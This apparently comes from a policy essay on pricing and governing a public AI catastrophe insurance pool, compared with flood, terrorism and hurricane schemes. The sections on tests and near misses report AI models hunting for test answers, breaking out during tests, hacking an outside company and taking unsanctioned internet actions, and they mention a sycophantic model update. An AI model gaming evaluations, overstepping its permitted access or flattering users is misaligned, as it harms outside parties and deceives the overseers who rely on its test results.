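A public AI loss pool would have to set prices before it had covered a catastrophe. The flood program was in much the same position in 1968, and its pricing went wrong in six ways that have counterparts in AI. Whether a pool would repeat them depends a good deal on its customers. It could study each customer closely if it indemnified five frontier developers, but not if it sold policies to thousands of hospitals and law firms.

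### Leaving out the rare catastrophe

The flood program based its income target on years that happened to contain no catastrophe. An AI pool would have no loss record, so it would have to start from an estimate. Suppose the danger is a $50 billion disaster, and informed people put its yearly probability anywhere between 0.1% and 2%. The expected loss is then between $50 million and $1 billion a year. Estimates of flood losses have differed by much less. In 2017 the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of yearly claims was about 40% higher than FEMA's.

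Experience narrows the range very slowly. Ten years without a disaster have a 99% chance if the low figure is right and an 82% chance if the high one is. Suppose the pool's managers first consider the two figures equally likely and charge the average of the two prices. The table shows how they should revise that price using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

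| What has happened | Chance that the low figure is right | Fair yearly price |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | $525 million |
| Ten quiet years | 55% | $480 million |
| Fifty quiet years | 72% | $313 million |
| Ten quiet years, then a disaster | 6% | $946 million |

Ten quiet years justify a price cut of about 9%, but the managers would need 154 quiet years to be 95% sure that the low estimate of risk is right. One disaster nearly doubles the fair price, when the pool is already deep in debt.

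If the managers charge $50 million a year and the high figure is right, they will have $500 million after ten years and must borrow $49.5 billion when the disaster comes. A pool that charged $1 billion a year would still have to borrow $40 billion, so a correct price doesn't prevent the debt. Ignoring interest and assuming no further disasters, that pool could repay its loan in 40 years, while the one charging $50 million would need 990.

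The size of the disaster is uncertain too. If it could cost anything from $20 billion to $100 billion, the fair price lies between $20 million and $2 billion.

Insurers have coped with some catastrophes despite having very little data. Trout points out that cyber insurers' claims in 2017 came to only 32.4% of their premiums, even though the WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks that year caused insured losses of about $60 million and $3 billion. He distinguishes risks that insurers know about but can't measure well, which they tend to price adequately, from risks they haven't thought of. Life insurers model pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, but property insurers hadn't recognised their exposure to pandemics and lost heavily.

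In Trout's 2024 proposal, experts estimate the probability of each disaster on a list. A pool that relies on such a list would charge nothing for a disaster that nobody listed. The flood program's old rates had this defect because they left out heavy rain and coastal erosion.

An AI pool would probably repeat this failure in a different form. Its designers are unlikely to leave out catastrophes, which are the reason for having a pool. They are more likely to price them too low and then find nothing in the claims record to correct the price. They could also start too high, but people could then cite every quiet year as a reason to cut the price. The government made a similar mistake in the 1970s, when its estimate for nuclear accidents was far too low.

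### One model, many industries

The price also has to allow for correlated losses, because a flawed update to a model reaches all of its customers at once. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, and withdrew the update a week later because the model had become so flattering that it reinforced some users' delusions. Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

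When a hospital in Ohio and a bank in Germany depend on the same AI model, reinsurers can't easily balance losses from its failure against unrelated risks elsewhere. Leung and colleagues consider this concentration the clearest new problem in insuring AI, because one failure at a model provider can cause losses for many insurers at once.

Suppose a pool covers 10,000 businesses, each of which would lose $1 million if its model failed, and 2,700 of them use the same provider. If that provider's model fails, the pool pays $2.7 billion, or $1.35 billion if half of those businesses can switch to another provider in time. Most companies that build AI applications keep a second provider as a backup. A backup helps much more in an outage, which everyone notices, than when a model has been giving slightly wrong medical advice for a month.

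Some causes would affect all the providers. A court ruling could expand liability for every company that uses AI, or attackers could exploit a flaw in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. Researchers have so far demonstrated such attacks only in experiments. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* judges the present risk of correlated losses to be low or manageable, partly because insurers exclude them. That reason would not apply to a public pool, whose purpose would be to cover the losses that insurers exclude. FEMA at least had the addresses of the buildings it insured, but nobody systematically tracks how many AI agents depend on the same few providers.

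### Rating by computing power

Like a rate based on flood zones, a fee based on computing power charges every model of a certain size the same, however carefully its developers built it. Size is probably related to danger, as flood zones are, but models of similar ability can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from comparable models made by different companies, the results varied widely, apparently because the models had different safeguards.

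Suppose five developers train models of the same size. Four have an expected loss of $100 million a year each, and the fifth, which has weaker safeguards, has one of $400 million. A fee based on size alone charges each of them $160 million. The fifth developer could bring its expected loss down to $100 million by spending $150 million a year on safeguards. That would be well worth doing, since it prevents $300 million of losses. But the shared fee falls only from $160 million to $100 million, so the developer would spend $150 million to save $60 million. (A homeowner in a pool of millions would have saved practically nothing, so a small pool does soften the problem.)

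Trout criticised the old nuclear fee for depending only on a plant's power output, and a milder version of this objection applies to his own proposal. He wants fees to reflect each developer's risk, but experts answering his sample survey question, about the danger of "an AI trained on compute x", would be rating a size class. A fee on training runs also misses later improvements, such as those from giving a finished model more computing time for each answer.

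Broad rate classes were understandable in the flood program, which covered millions of buildings and often didn't know their elevations. A pool with five AI developers could assess each one individually, as nuclear insurers do when they send engineers to each plant and vary premiums by up to about 40% according to what they find. Such a pool is likely to use crude classes only if Congress writes a simple formula into law.

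Similar pricing failures are likely in a pool that sells to thousands of businesses, at least at first. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests a scoring system like the one American property insurers use for fire protection, which grades each community's water supply, equipment and training. A comparable score for AI agents could cover their safeguards, monitoring and test results, but someone would have to develop it and keep it current.

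### Tests that age faster than maps

Most plans for pricing AI risk use safety tests the way flood insurance uses flood maps, but the tests go out of date much faster. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete unaided has been doubling about every four months, or growing about eightfold a year. Task length isn't the same as risk, but a test from last December may describe a system with very different abilities from the one now in use. Trout suggests repeating his expert survey at regular intervals, such as once a year, and keeping the fee scale fixed between surveys.

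The risk can change even if the model doesn't. Paving over fields upstream makes an old house more likely to flood, and better attackers make an old AI system more likely to fail. The typical time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours by 2026, according to an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re cited by CSIS. Criminals used to ignore small businesses because a skilled ransomware team was expensive. An AI agent that does the team's work could make those businesses worth attacking, and testing their own systems would not reveal the change.

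Insurers also struggle to get good tests. Gallagher Re found that developers were restricting access to their most capable models and that public benchmarks had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, which left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

A test may also fail to measure what it should, because an AI model, unlike a river, can look for the answers. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to find the answers to the test they were taking. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs.

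Old tests could also make the price too high. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares an index of AI incidents with an index of use and finds that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. The data are noisy and mix very different kinds of harm, but the direction is plausible, since developers fix common faults and users learn what a model is bad at. Frequent updates also remove old vulnerabilities before anyone exploits them. But the worst incidents have become more serious, from an airline chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025, and this trend matters more for a pool that covers catastrophes.

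Out-of-date ratings are likely, probably more so than any other fault on the list. Some private standards already require new technical tests every quarter, and a public pool could do the same. Its results would then be at most a few months old, which is only tolerable for AI, though it would be excellent for a flood map.

### Models already in use

The flood program gave discounts to buildings that already existed and let those discounts pass to each new owner. An AI pool could do something similar by accident. If it charged developers a fee for each training run, they would pay nothing for models trained before the program began, even though customers might go on using those models for years.

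Even when a developer has paid the fee for a model, the rate may turn out to be too low. Suppose the fee is $10 million, which equals the expected loss at the forecast level of use, and use then quadruples. That is plausible, since business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300% in 2025. If the risk rises in proportion to use, the expected loss is now $40 million, but the fee is still $10 million.

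AI models don't stay in use as long as houses do. Developers replace their models within a year or two because customers want better ones, so a lasting stock of underpriced models is unlikely. A yearly charge based on actual use would remove most of the remaining underpricing. The main exception is a model that its developer has published for anyone to download. The developer can't withdraw it or count its users, so a fee at release may be the only one the pool can ever collect.

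### Repeat claimants and near misses

A catastrophe pool for developers is unlikely to repeat the flood program's trouble with repetitive loss properties. The first claim might not come for decades, and a developer would presumably have lost its customers or its licence to operate by the time it caused a second $50 billion disaster.

A developer could, however, have repeated near misses without the pool noticing. Soon after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Meta reported that one of its models had reached the open internet during a test and hacked an outside company. None of the summer's incidents did substantial harm, so none would have led to a large claim. A pool that raised its price only after claims would have charged both companies the same as before.

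If a pool raised premiums after near misses, developers would report fewer of them. Aviation addresses this problem by removing names from voluntary reports and giving the people who file them some protection from punishment. But a pool can't use a report to raise a developer's premium if the report doesn't name the developer. For pricing, it would need compulsory reports of serious incidents, like those Illinois now requires within 72 hours. It could use anonymous reports to learn which precautions work.

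Repeat claimants are more of a danger for a pool that sells policies to ordinary businesses, particularly if it must accept every applicant. A company could keep a faulty customer-service agent running and claim for its errors every year. The pool can avoid this by raising the company's premium or making repairs a condition of renewal. American malpractice insurers went further in anaesthesia by sharing their claims files with the profession's society, which used them to work out safer practices. Anaesthetists who adopted these practices got premium reductions of 15 to 25%. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though better equipment and drugs presumably helped too.

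### Who would buy

A voluntary pool would suffer from adverse selection. In the example of the five developers, the four safer ones each pay $60 million more than their expected loss. They would leave, and the pool would then collect $160 million to cover an expected loss of $400 million. The largest developers could also insure themselves through their own subsidiaries.

Compulsory membership would fix this, and it would be far easier to enforce than it was for floods. An agency could check five developers in an afternoon, whereas lenders had to check millions of mortgages and often didn't. The main gap would be that a company could avoid joining by training its model just below the size threshold. So this failure is unlikely in a compulsory pool for developers and likely in a voluntary one.

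Adverse selection is likely among businesses that use AI but don't develop it, unless the cover is bundled with other insurance. CSIS considers insurers' ignorance of what their customers do the most basic obstacle to insuring AI, and insurers may not realise how little they know. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey of businesses, only one in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

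### Would cheap cover make developers careless?

Many homeowners ignored the price of flood insurance or never learned how it related to their risk. Frontier AI developers are few and well informed. They employ people to calculate their risks and can change a release date in a week, whereas raising a house takes months. They would probably respond more strongly to mispriced insurance than homeowners did.

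If the five developers instead pose equal risks and together have a 2% yearly chance of causing a $50 billion disaster, each has a 0.4% chance. One of them has $20 billion of assets, which is the most it can lose, and is considering safety work that would halve its risk.

| Arrangement | Developer's expected yearly cost | Yearly saving from halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| No pool | $80 million | $40 million |
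| Pool with a flat fee of $10 million | $10 million | None |
| Pool that charges each developer its expected loss | $200 million | $100 million |

An accurate price gives the developer more reason to be careful than it would have without a pool, because the developer also pays for the $30 billion in losses that victims would otherwise bear. A low flat fee gives the developer no reason to be careful, so on these figures badly priced cover is worse than no cover.

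But even $100 million is small beside the other sums involved. OpenAI spent more than $5 billion on research and development in 2024, according to an estimate Trout cites, and technology companies' yearly spending on AI infrastructure was on track to reach about $400 billion. A developer that thinks it could lose the market by delaying three months won't delay to save $100 million. Trout thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run OpenAI and xAI, wouldn't act much differently even if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

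He attributes this to competition, which rewards some kinds of safety work and not others. Customers will pay for a model that invents fewer facts, so developers work hard on that, but a lower chance of a rare catastrophe doesn't win customers. He points to reports of hurried tests for dangerous capabilities, and to OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems. This evidence is suggestive, though companies reorganise for many reasons. If he is right, developers already take too little care over catastrophes, and an underpriced pool would make them only slightly less careful.

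Reputation works in the other direction, because a serious AI accident could turn the public against the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 did for nuclear power, and insurance would not bring customers back. American reactor operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, but only after that accident. A careless developer bears only part of the damage to the industry's reputation, so reputation alone probably gives it too little reason to take care.

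Underpricing would probably change developers' behaviour less than one might expect of such sophisticated companies, because premiums of this size are a minor cost to them. The conditions attached to cover may matter more. Cyber insurers often refuse to cover a company that doesn't use multi-factor authentication, and an AI pool could likewise refuse a developer that skipped certain tests. If the law required cover, that developer would risk having to stop work, which is much worse than paying an extra $100 million. A pool that charged low premiums and set no conditions would waste that leverage.

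### Ways to find a price

Expert surveys are the quickest way to get an estimate, though Trout acknowledges that his scoring method needs more testing. Disasters are rare, so it will take a long time to find out which experts were right.

The agency also has to decide how to combine the experts' estimates. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of the $50 billion disaster at 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 1% and 2%. The median gives a price of $100 million, and the average gives $340 million. If the experts are equally credible, the average is the better choice for an expected loss because it takes into account how high the highest estimates are.

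Performance tests work much better for ordinary failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives a formula that multiplies the cost of a failure by its probability and by the amount of use. It then adjusts for the system's design, the industry and the risk of correlated losses, and adds a profit margin. Suppose a customer-service agent handles two million conversations a year and fails badly in 1 of every 100,000, and each failure costs $5,000. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. If good design lowers that by 20%, a sensitive industry then raises it by 50% and correlated losses add another 20%, the expected loss becomes $144,000. If profit is 10% of the premium, the premium is $160,000.

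Testers could check the failure rate in this example. If they ran about 300,000 trial conversations that resembled real use and saw no bad failure, they could be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than 1 in 100,000. They can't test the odds of a disaster that might happen once in a thousand years this way. Red teaming, in which experts try to break a system, can show how bad a failure might get but not how often it will happen. The 20% for correlated losses is close to a guess, although correlated losses would account for most of a public pool's price.

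Catastrophe models are meant to supply that number. Flood models can draw on long records of rainfall and river levels and on the physics of water. AI has nothing equivalent, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that modelling firms start with detailed scenarios and estimates of the losses they would cause. In cyber insurance, Trout thinks that published estimates of a catastrophic loss may agree to within a factor of ten, after allowing for their different definitions. A tenfold range for AI losses would still improve on the hundredfold one above. A model can also show which customers share a provider, which is useful even if the probability of failure remains a guess.

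The remaining idea is to infer the government's price from private premiums. If private insurers cover the first losses, their premiums put an upper limit on their own estimate of the risk to the government, because a loss must exhaust their layer before it reaches the government's. Insurers mentioned a price of 6 to 10% of the maximum payout to Trout, which implies that they put the yearly chance of exhausting their layer no higher than that. That limit is well above the 2% at the top of the range, so it barely helps the government set its price.

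Catastrophe bonds could cover higher losses and so give a more useful price. But investors know far less about the AI models than the developers do, so they would need the same costly risk assessment that the bond was supposed to replace. These bonds supply only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber market.

Private premiums could be more useful for comparing developers. If insurers charge one developer twice as much as another to cover the first $500 million of losses, the government could keep that ratio in its own fees, whatever total it decides to raise. This would be a mistake if the developer with the most small accidents isn't the one most likely to cause a catastrophe. Still, these fees would charge a developer more for being careless, which a fee based on size would not.

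## Which political failures an AI pool would repeat

Even if an AI pool found the right price, Congress would have to let the pool charge it. Congress raised flood insurance premiums in 2012, then cut many of them two years later. It also kept lending to the program and later cancelled $16 billion of the debt.

### Five companies instead of a million homeowners

By Marron's figures, the flood discount saved each policyholder who had it an average of $1,065 a year and cost each household about $11. If an AI pool charged five frontier developers a total of $50 million a year for a risk that costs $1 billion a year, each developer would save $190 million and each household would bear about $8. Taxpayers would have no more reason to notice than they did with floods, but five companies can organise far more easily than a million homeowners. A developer that spent $10 million a year lobbying to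 keep its discount would save 19 times what it spent.

Developers have few votes, though, and the plea of hardship that worked for homeowners would be less convincing from them. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. (Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12.) If each had half of that, a full-price fee of $200 million would be 0.4% of its revenue. Revenue isn't profit, and both companies spend enormous sums, but it would be hard to present this fee as a hardship.

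Large developers could also argue for low fees on behalf of small ones. A flat fee of $200 million would have been twice the annualised revenue of Cohere, a smaller AI company, based on Trout's mid-2025 figure of about $100 million. Large developers could also warn about jobs, or about losing to Chinese competitors that pay nothing into the pool. The China argument is probably the most dangerous, because it gives members of Congress who dislike big technology companies a reason to vote for cheap cover. At 0.4% of revenue, the fee would hardly slow anyone down, but nobody can prove how much it would reduce a lead over Chinese competitors.

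A pool that sold policies to clinics and law firms would have politics much more like those of flood insurance, because it would have customers in every district and some of them couldn't afford the full price.

### Public pools that have stayed solvent

Britain created Pool Re in 1993, after IRA bombings had made terrorism cover for commercial buildings impossible to buy. Pool Re is a reinsurer owned by the insurers that use it. Those insurers pay the first losses from an attack, Pool Re pays the next ones from its savings and private reinsurance, and the Treasury has promised to lend whatever else it needs. Premiums depend partly on the policyholder's postcode.

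According to Pool Re (2026), the pool has paid £634 million for 13 attacks, built up a £7.4 billion fund and never needed the Treasury's loan. It has also paid the Treasury £2.37 billion for the guarantee. Its members' share of the first losses rose from £275 million before April 2025 to £536 million a year later. We would expect that share to fall if insurers were pushing their risks onto the government.

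But Pool Re has never faced a loss on the scale of Hurricane Katrina. Its total claims over 33 years are less than a tenth of its present fund, and between 2016 and 2025 it paid its members almost as much in dividends (£597 million) as it has ever paid in claims. A pool that charged too little for a rare catastrophe could have the same record. Pool Re is good evidence that a public pool can charge premiums and save them for decades, but it is little evidence of how politicians would treat the pool after a huge attack.

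Flood Re, which opened in Britain in 2016, deliberately charges too little. It reinsures the flood part of home insurance at fixed, subsidised prices, expects to lose money on this every year, and covers the loss with a levy on household insurers (Flood Re, 2026). Flood Re reports that the levy raised £135 million in the year to March 2025, while insurance revenue was £65.8 million. That is about £390 of levy and £190 of revenue for each of its 346,200 policies.

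Britain's Flood Re is funded much as HUD recommended for American flood insurance in 1966, except that insurers pay for the discount instead of taxpayers. They pay every year, before floods happen, so the discount doesn't turn into debt. Reinsurance News reports that Flood Re made a £48.8 million profit in the year to March 2026 and held £1.07 billion in invested and liquid assets. An underpriced pool can therefore stay solvent if somebody else pays the difference on time.

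The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund is a closer comparison, because it has paid for several catastrophes. Florida set it up in 1993, after Hurricane Andrew bankrupted at least 11 insurers. Almost every home insurer in the state must buy reinsurance from it. An independent actuary calculates the premiums from hurricane models, and the fund adds 25% to build its reserves but nothing for profit. It pays at most $17 billion for one season, after insurers cover the first losses.

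The storms of 2004 and 2005 cost the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund about $9.4 billion, according to the yearly figures in its *2025 Annual Report*. The fund ran short and borrowed more than $2.6 billion from investors, backing the bonds with a surcharge on most of the state's property and casualty insurance, including car insurance. It has since cleared that debt. Its balance fell from $15 billion to about $4 billion after Irma in 2017 and Ian in 2022, but its *Claims-Paying Capacity Estimates* (2026) projects $12.08 billion by the end of 2026. This year's storms are unlikely to change that much, because insurers as a group bear the first $11.93 billion and Hurricane Isaias had caused $582 million of insured losses in Florida by mid-October (Rabb, *Isaias*, 2026).

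Florida was also very lucky. It had no insured hurricane losses from 2006 to 2016, Collier and colleagues note, so the fund had 11 years to recover. In 2009 it was still about $7 billion short of what it could legally owe after a terrible season, according to Insurance Journal's *Hurricane Losses Color Florida's Deficit* (2009). Even so, the fund used its quiet years to save, while the federal flood program had almost nothing at the end of its own quiet years before 2005.

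### Temporary discounts that become permanent

Congress meant the flood discount for old buildings to disappear over time, but it lasted. An AI pool would probably repeat this mistake through exemptions for small developers. Florida's hurricane fund shows how a temporary exemption can become permanent. In 2004 the state exempted medical malpractice insurance from the fund's surcharges until June 2007. It extended the exemption for three years at a time in 2007, 2010, 2013 and 2016, then made it permanent in 2017.

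Exempting small AI companies might do little harm while they stay small. But Trout put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion in 2025, and within about a year Anthropic was one of two companies sharing $100 billion. An exemption based on a company's current size would end automatically as the company grew. The flood discount was harder to get rid of because it was based on a house's construction date, which never changes.

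Legislatures sometimes end temporary favours. In 2007 Florida let insurers buy up to $12 billion of extra cover from the hurricane fund for three seasons. By the 2008–09 season the fund could have owed $27.8 billion but held only $2.8 billion. In 2009 the state began to cut the extra cover by $2 billion a year and raise its price steeply, and by 2014 the extra cover had ended. The danger to the fund was obvious and immediate, which is rarely true of the cost of a small exemption.

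### Reforms reversed by the people who pay

After a disaster, an AI pool would have to raise its fees. In the earlier example, the fair price rises from $480 million a year after ten quiet years to $946 million after a disaster, an extra $93 million for each of five developers. A reversal like the one in 2014 seems less likely for an AI pool, because Congress kept the 25% yearly increases for businesses and second homes that year, and AI developers resemble those owners more than a family that might lose its only home.

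Rate increases are also easier to keep when everyone pays a bit more. France funds its natural disaster scheme with a national surcharge on insurance, which rose from 12% to 20% in January 2025 (Newcastle University, 2026). No group faced a much higher rate than the rest, but this kind of surcharge gives nobody a reason to reduce their own risk.

The greater danger for an AI pool is that legislators will quietly cut its charges. Florida required its hurricane fund to add a 25% savings charge in 2006 and repealed the requirement in 2007, which cost the fund roughly $300 million a year. The state began restoring the charge in 2009, in steps of five percentage points. The Florida Senate's *SB 1448* (2026), introduced while the fund's balance was recovering, would have made the charge optional and set it to zero for one year. The bill died in committee in March. The earlier repeal did not leave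 the fund short because no hurricane hit Florida before the charge returned.

An AI pool would probably repeat this failure, but less visibly, because a small group of developers could push for similar cuts after every year with few losses without needing a public campaign. If the pool sold coverage to thousands of small businesses, a public reversal like the one in 2014 would also be likely.

### Capped increases

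The flood program's cap on annual premium increases delays the full price, but flood risk grows slowly enough for premiums to reach it eventually. In an AI pool, the same cap could make an initially correct price too low. Suppose the pool starts by charging its expected loss of $100 million. If the expected loss then grows by 50% a year and premiums can rise by at most 18%, premiums will fall at least $32 million short after one year.

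| Years since the start | Expected loss | Highest premium allowed | Share of the risk covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | 100% |
| 1 | $150 million | $118 million | 79% |
| 2 | $225 million | $139 million | 62% |
| 3 | $338 million | $164 million | 49% |
| 4 | $506 million | $194 million | 38% |
| 5 | $759 million | $229 million | 30% |

By year five the pool has undercharged by a total of $1.1 billion. If the risk then stopped growing, the premium would need eight more increases to catch up, and the pool would lose another $2 billion in the meantime.

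Nobody knows whether AI risk will grow by 50% a year, but a gap would open at any rate above 18%.

Congress probably wouldn't cap fees to spare rich developers from hardship, though it might well choose an 18% cap for a pool of small businesses. With developers, it is more likely to cap fees by accident, by writing dollar amounts into the law. The $25 surcharge that Congress added to flood policies in 2014 was still $25 in GAO's 2023 example. After five years, a fee fixed at $100 million would cover only 13% of the risk in the table.

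### Higher borrowing limits and cancelled debt

Congress would almost certainly raise an AI pool's borrowing limit after a large loss, as it raised the flood program's limit after Katrina so that flooded families could be paid. Suppose a faulty model injures 50,000 patients and the pool reaches its limit after paying half of them. Congress would be right to raise the limit for the rest, because they had no say in what the developers paid into the pool.

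Florida's $17 billion limit has held for more than a decade, but it hasn't had a real test because the fund's most expensive storm, Irma, cost it only about $7.5 billion.

It is less certain that Congress would cancel an AI pool's debt. The debt it cancelled in 2017 was owed by a program that insured ordinary homeowners, and forgiving billions owed by AI companies would be much less popular. But the surviving companies could fairly complain if they were repaying a loan for a disaster that a competitor had caused. Congress or the Treasury would probably help them by postponing the post-event assessment year after year, and CBO has a similar worry about the terrorism program. Congress could also cancel the debt openly, but that would be harder to pass.

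### Short renewals

A law creating an AI pool would probably have an expiry date because the technology is so new. That alone needn't lead to dozens of short extensions. Congress renewed the terrorism program for several years at a time in the 2015 and 2019 acts listed in the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). But every renewal of an AI pool with risk-based fees would reopen an argument about premiums, which doesn't happen with the terrorism program because it charges nothing in advance.

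A lapse would also cause trouble if the law required developers to have insurance, because the government would have to either stop their work or suspend the requirement. It would surely suspend the requirement, as some mortgage lenders did during the flood program's lapse in 2025. A pool with both an expiry date and disputed prices is therefore likely to get short renewals, which a pool with neither could avoid.

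### The plan for a federal reinsurer

Collier and colleagues' proposal, published by the Brookings Institution in March 2026, is meant to use the government's cheap borrowing while keeping politics out of the price. A federal reinsurer, US Re, would cover home insurers' most extreme losses from disasters such as hurricanes and wildfires, but not floods, at least at first. It would have a long authorisation and a scientific board with staggered terms. It would pay only for losses above a very high threshold, so private insurers and reinsurers would keep most of the business.

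The plan also relies on distance from voters. Homeowners see their flood insurance bills and know that the government set the price. US Re would charge insurers instead, so its price would be a small, barely visible part of a private bill. That should reduce the pressure on Congress, though Pool Re and the Florida fund show that insurers then become the interested party. Collier and colleagues concede that no public reinsurer could be completely immune from political pressure, particularly as the president's authority grows.

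The insurance industry was unenthusiastic. Dave Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association said the plan didn't address the real causes of high premiums, such as growing risk and inadequate building codes, according to Insurance Journal's *Is a Federal Reinsurance Backstop the Answer to Home Insurance Challenges?* (2026).

R Street Institute's *Why a Federal Reinsurer Remains a Bad Idea* predicts that US Re, the proposed federal reinsurer, would charge too little and drive out private reinsurers. It counts $805 billion of capital at traditional reinsurers and another $120 billion in catastrophe bonds and similar products. It also notes that investors put about $32 billion into new and existing reinsurers after the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005, without any federal reinsurer. It cites the federal flood program and the Florida fund as evidence against public pools, calling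 them "either insolvent or courting insolvency". That is unfair to the Florida fund, which was projected to have a balance of $12.08 billion by May 2026.

R Street treats US Re's low cost as a sign of underpricing, but a public reinsurer can also charge less because it has no investors who want a return for the risk. Suppose a private reinsurer charges $250 million for cover with an expected loss of $100 million. If US Re charged $130 million, it would cover the expected loss and have $30 million left for its own costs. But if the true expected loss were $200 million, the same $130 million would be a large subsidy, and the price alone wouldn't show which was the case. A study of Australia's public cyclone reinsurance, which Collier and colleagues cite, found that premiums fell by 21%, but that doesn't show whether the new price covers the risk.

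Crowding out private cover is a smaller worry for AI than for hurricanes, because reinsurers sell very little cover for correlated AI losses, although they have plenty of capital. Underpricing is a bigger worry, because AI has no loss record comparable to the century of storms that hurricane modellers can use. Without one, an AI pool's managers could choose a low estimate under political pressure and sincerely defend it.

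### Which safeguards would last

No Congress can stop a later one from changing an ordinary law, but a safeguard can still be useful if undoing it requires a public vote or breaks a contract with someone who will sue.

Independent rate-setting does fairly well by this standard. When an agency can raise prices without a vote, Congress has to act to keep them low. FEMA introduced its 2021 pricing system without a vote, and Congress hasn't reversed it in five years, despite many complaints. Florida's arrangement is weaker. The actuary is independent, but three elected officials (the governor, the attorney general and the chief financial officer) must approve the premium formula unanimously, so any one of them can block an increase. A president who could dismiss US Re's board might also get lower prices without asking Congress.

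Expiry dates are the weakest safeguard, because Congress only has to extend them. Flood Re is supposed to close in 2039, when British insurers should be able to offer affordable cover at prices that reflect risk. Flood Re's *Transition Plan* (2023) says this depends on flood defences, building decisions and other things mostly outside the scheme's control. The number of policies it covers rose by 20% in the year to March 2025. The government has kept the closing date, but in July 2026 it backed a package that will cut Flood Re's price for contents-only cover in the two lowest property tax bands from £52 to £25 (Flood Re, 2026).

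There are good reasons for that cut. Flood Re had been spending more on repairs to homes in the two highest tax bands, which contain under 4% of British homes, than in the two lowest, which contain about 45%. But the cut also gives more households something to lose in 2039. The government's climate advisers say the date is already creating uncertainty in the insurance market and want a public decision about Flood Re's future within five years, according to PropertyCasualty360's *UK Flood Reinsurance's Unclear Future Poses Housing Risk* (2026).

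An AI pool's closing date would have the same problem. A fairly priced pool would lose its customers to private insurers with or without a closing date if those insurers were ready to take over, and Congress would extend the date if they weren't. The date would matter most if the pool had kept private insurers away with low prices, but the pool's members would then fight hardest for an extension.

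Private first layers are more durable because insurers write contracts and hold capital to cover them. Congress would have to take over those losses openly, though it might still do so, since insurers benefit when the government starts paying sooner. In 2007 Florida let insurers buy temporary cover from its hurricane fund for losses below the point where the fund normally starts paying. The state later ended that option, and the amount of first losses that insurers bear has grown from $4.7 billion in 2005 to $11.93 billion now. In an AI pool, a private layer would protect the government from small claims and keep insurers interested in prevention, but it wouldn't correct the price of the catastrophe cover above it.

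A hard payment limit protects the pool but not the government. Florida's fund owes only what it has and can borrow, up to $17 billion. In a season expected once in 250 years, total insured losses would be around $110 billion, so private insurers and reinsurers would have to pay most of that. If they failed, homeowners would turn to the state. Florida taxpayers already pay directly for a separate reinsurance program, which received $15 million from the state's general revenue for Hurricane Idalia, according to the State Board of Administration of Florida (2026). Similarly, if an AI pool had a $20 billion limit and a disaster cost $100 billion, the pool would pay victims 20 cents per dollar of loss, and Congress would probably pay some of the rest.

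Borrowing from investors instead of the Treasury may be a better safeguard than any of these. Congress could cancel the flood program's debt in one section of a relief bill because the Treasury was the lender. The Florida fund borrows from investors, so if the state abolished the surcharge that backs their bonds, it would risk a default, which would make future borrowing expensive or impossible. Borrowing this way costs more. When the fund sold $1 billion of bonds in 2024, it paid 0.93 percentage points more than the US Treasury did, a difference of $93 million a year on a $10 billion loan.

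Private lenders couldn't finance the losses from a very large AI disaster. Since 2023, no American state or local issuer has sold much more than $11 billion of bonds in a calendar year, so a pool that needed $50 billion would have to borrow from the Treasury. Investors would also want to know who would repay them.

### When the members can't pay

A post-event assessment works only if the people who owe it still have money after the disaster. The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund's surcharge largely meets this condition, because drivers in the rest of the state still need car insurance after a hurricane. The fund can tax about $92 billion a year in premiums, at up to 6% for one season's losses, or $5.5 billion a year. Insurance Journal's *Florida Hurricane Cat Fund Ready for Storm Season* (2017) notes that some critics call this a "hurricane tax", and drivers who live inland might reasonably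 agree.

The members of an AI pool sell similar products to the same customers, so an AI disaster could hurt them all at once. Suppose the pool borrows $30 billion at 4% interest and charges its members 3% of their revenue until they repay it.

| After the disaster | Members' yearly revenue | Yearly assessment | Time to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | $200 billion | $6 billion | About 6 years |
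| A member with 40% of the revenue fails, and the others lose half of theirs | $60 billion | $1.8 billion | About 28 years |
| The same member fails, and the others lose two-thirds | $40 billion | $1.2 billion | Never |

In the last row, the assessment barely covers the interest. The government could raise the assessment rate, but that might bankrupt another member and leave even fewer companies to pay.

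The risk that a large liability would bankrupt a member of the pool depends on who the members are. Trout thought it extremely unlikely that a $20 billion liability would bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, whose net assets are in the hundreds of billions. He thought it plausible for many start-ups, and uncertain for OpenAI and Anthropic, which might be able to raise the money if their investors stayed calm. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown enormously since mid-2025, when his figures date from, but investors may not stay calm after an AI disaster, and a company that relies on them to cover its costs could fail despite having tens of billions in revenue.

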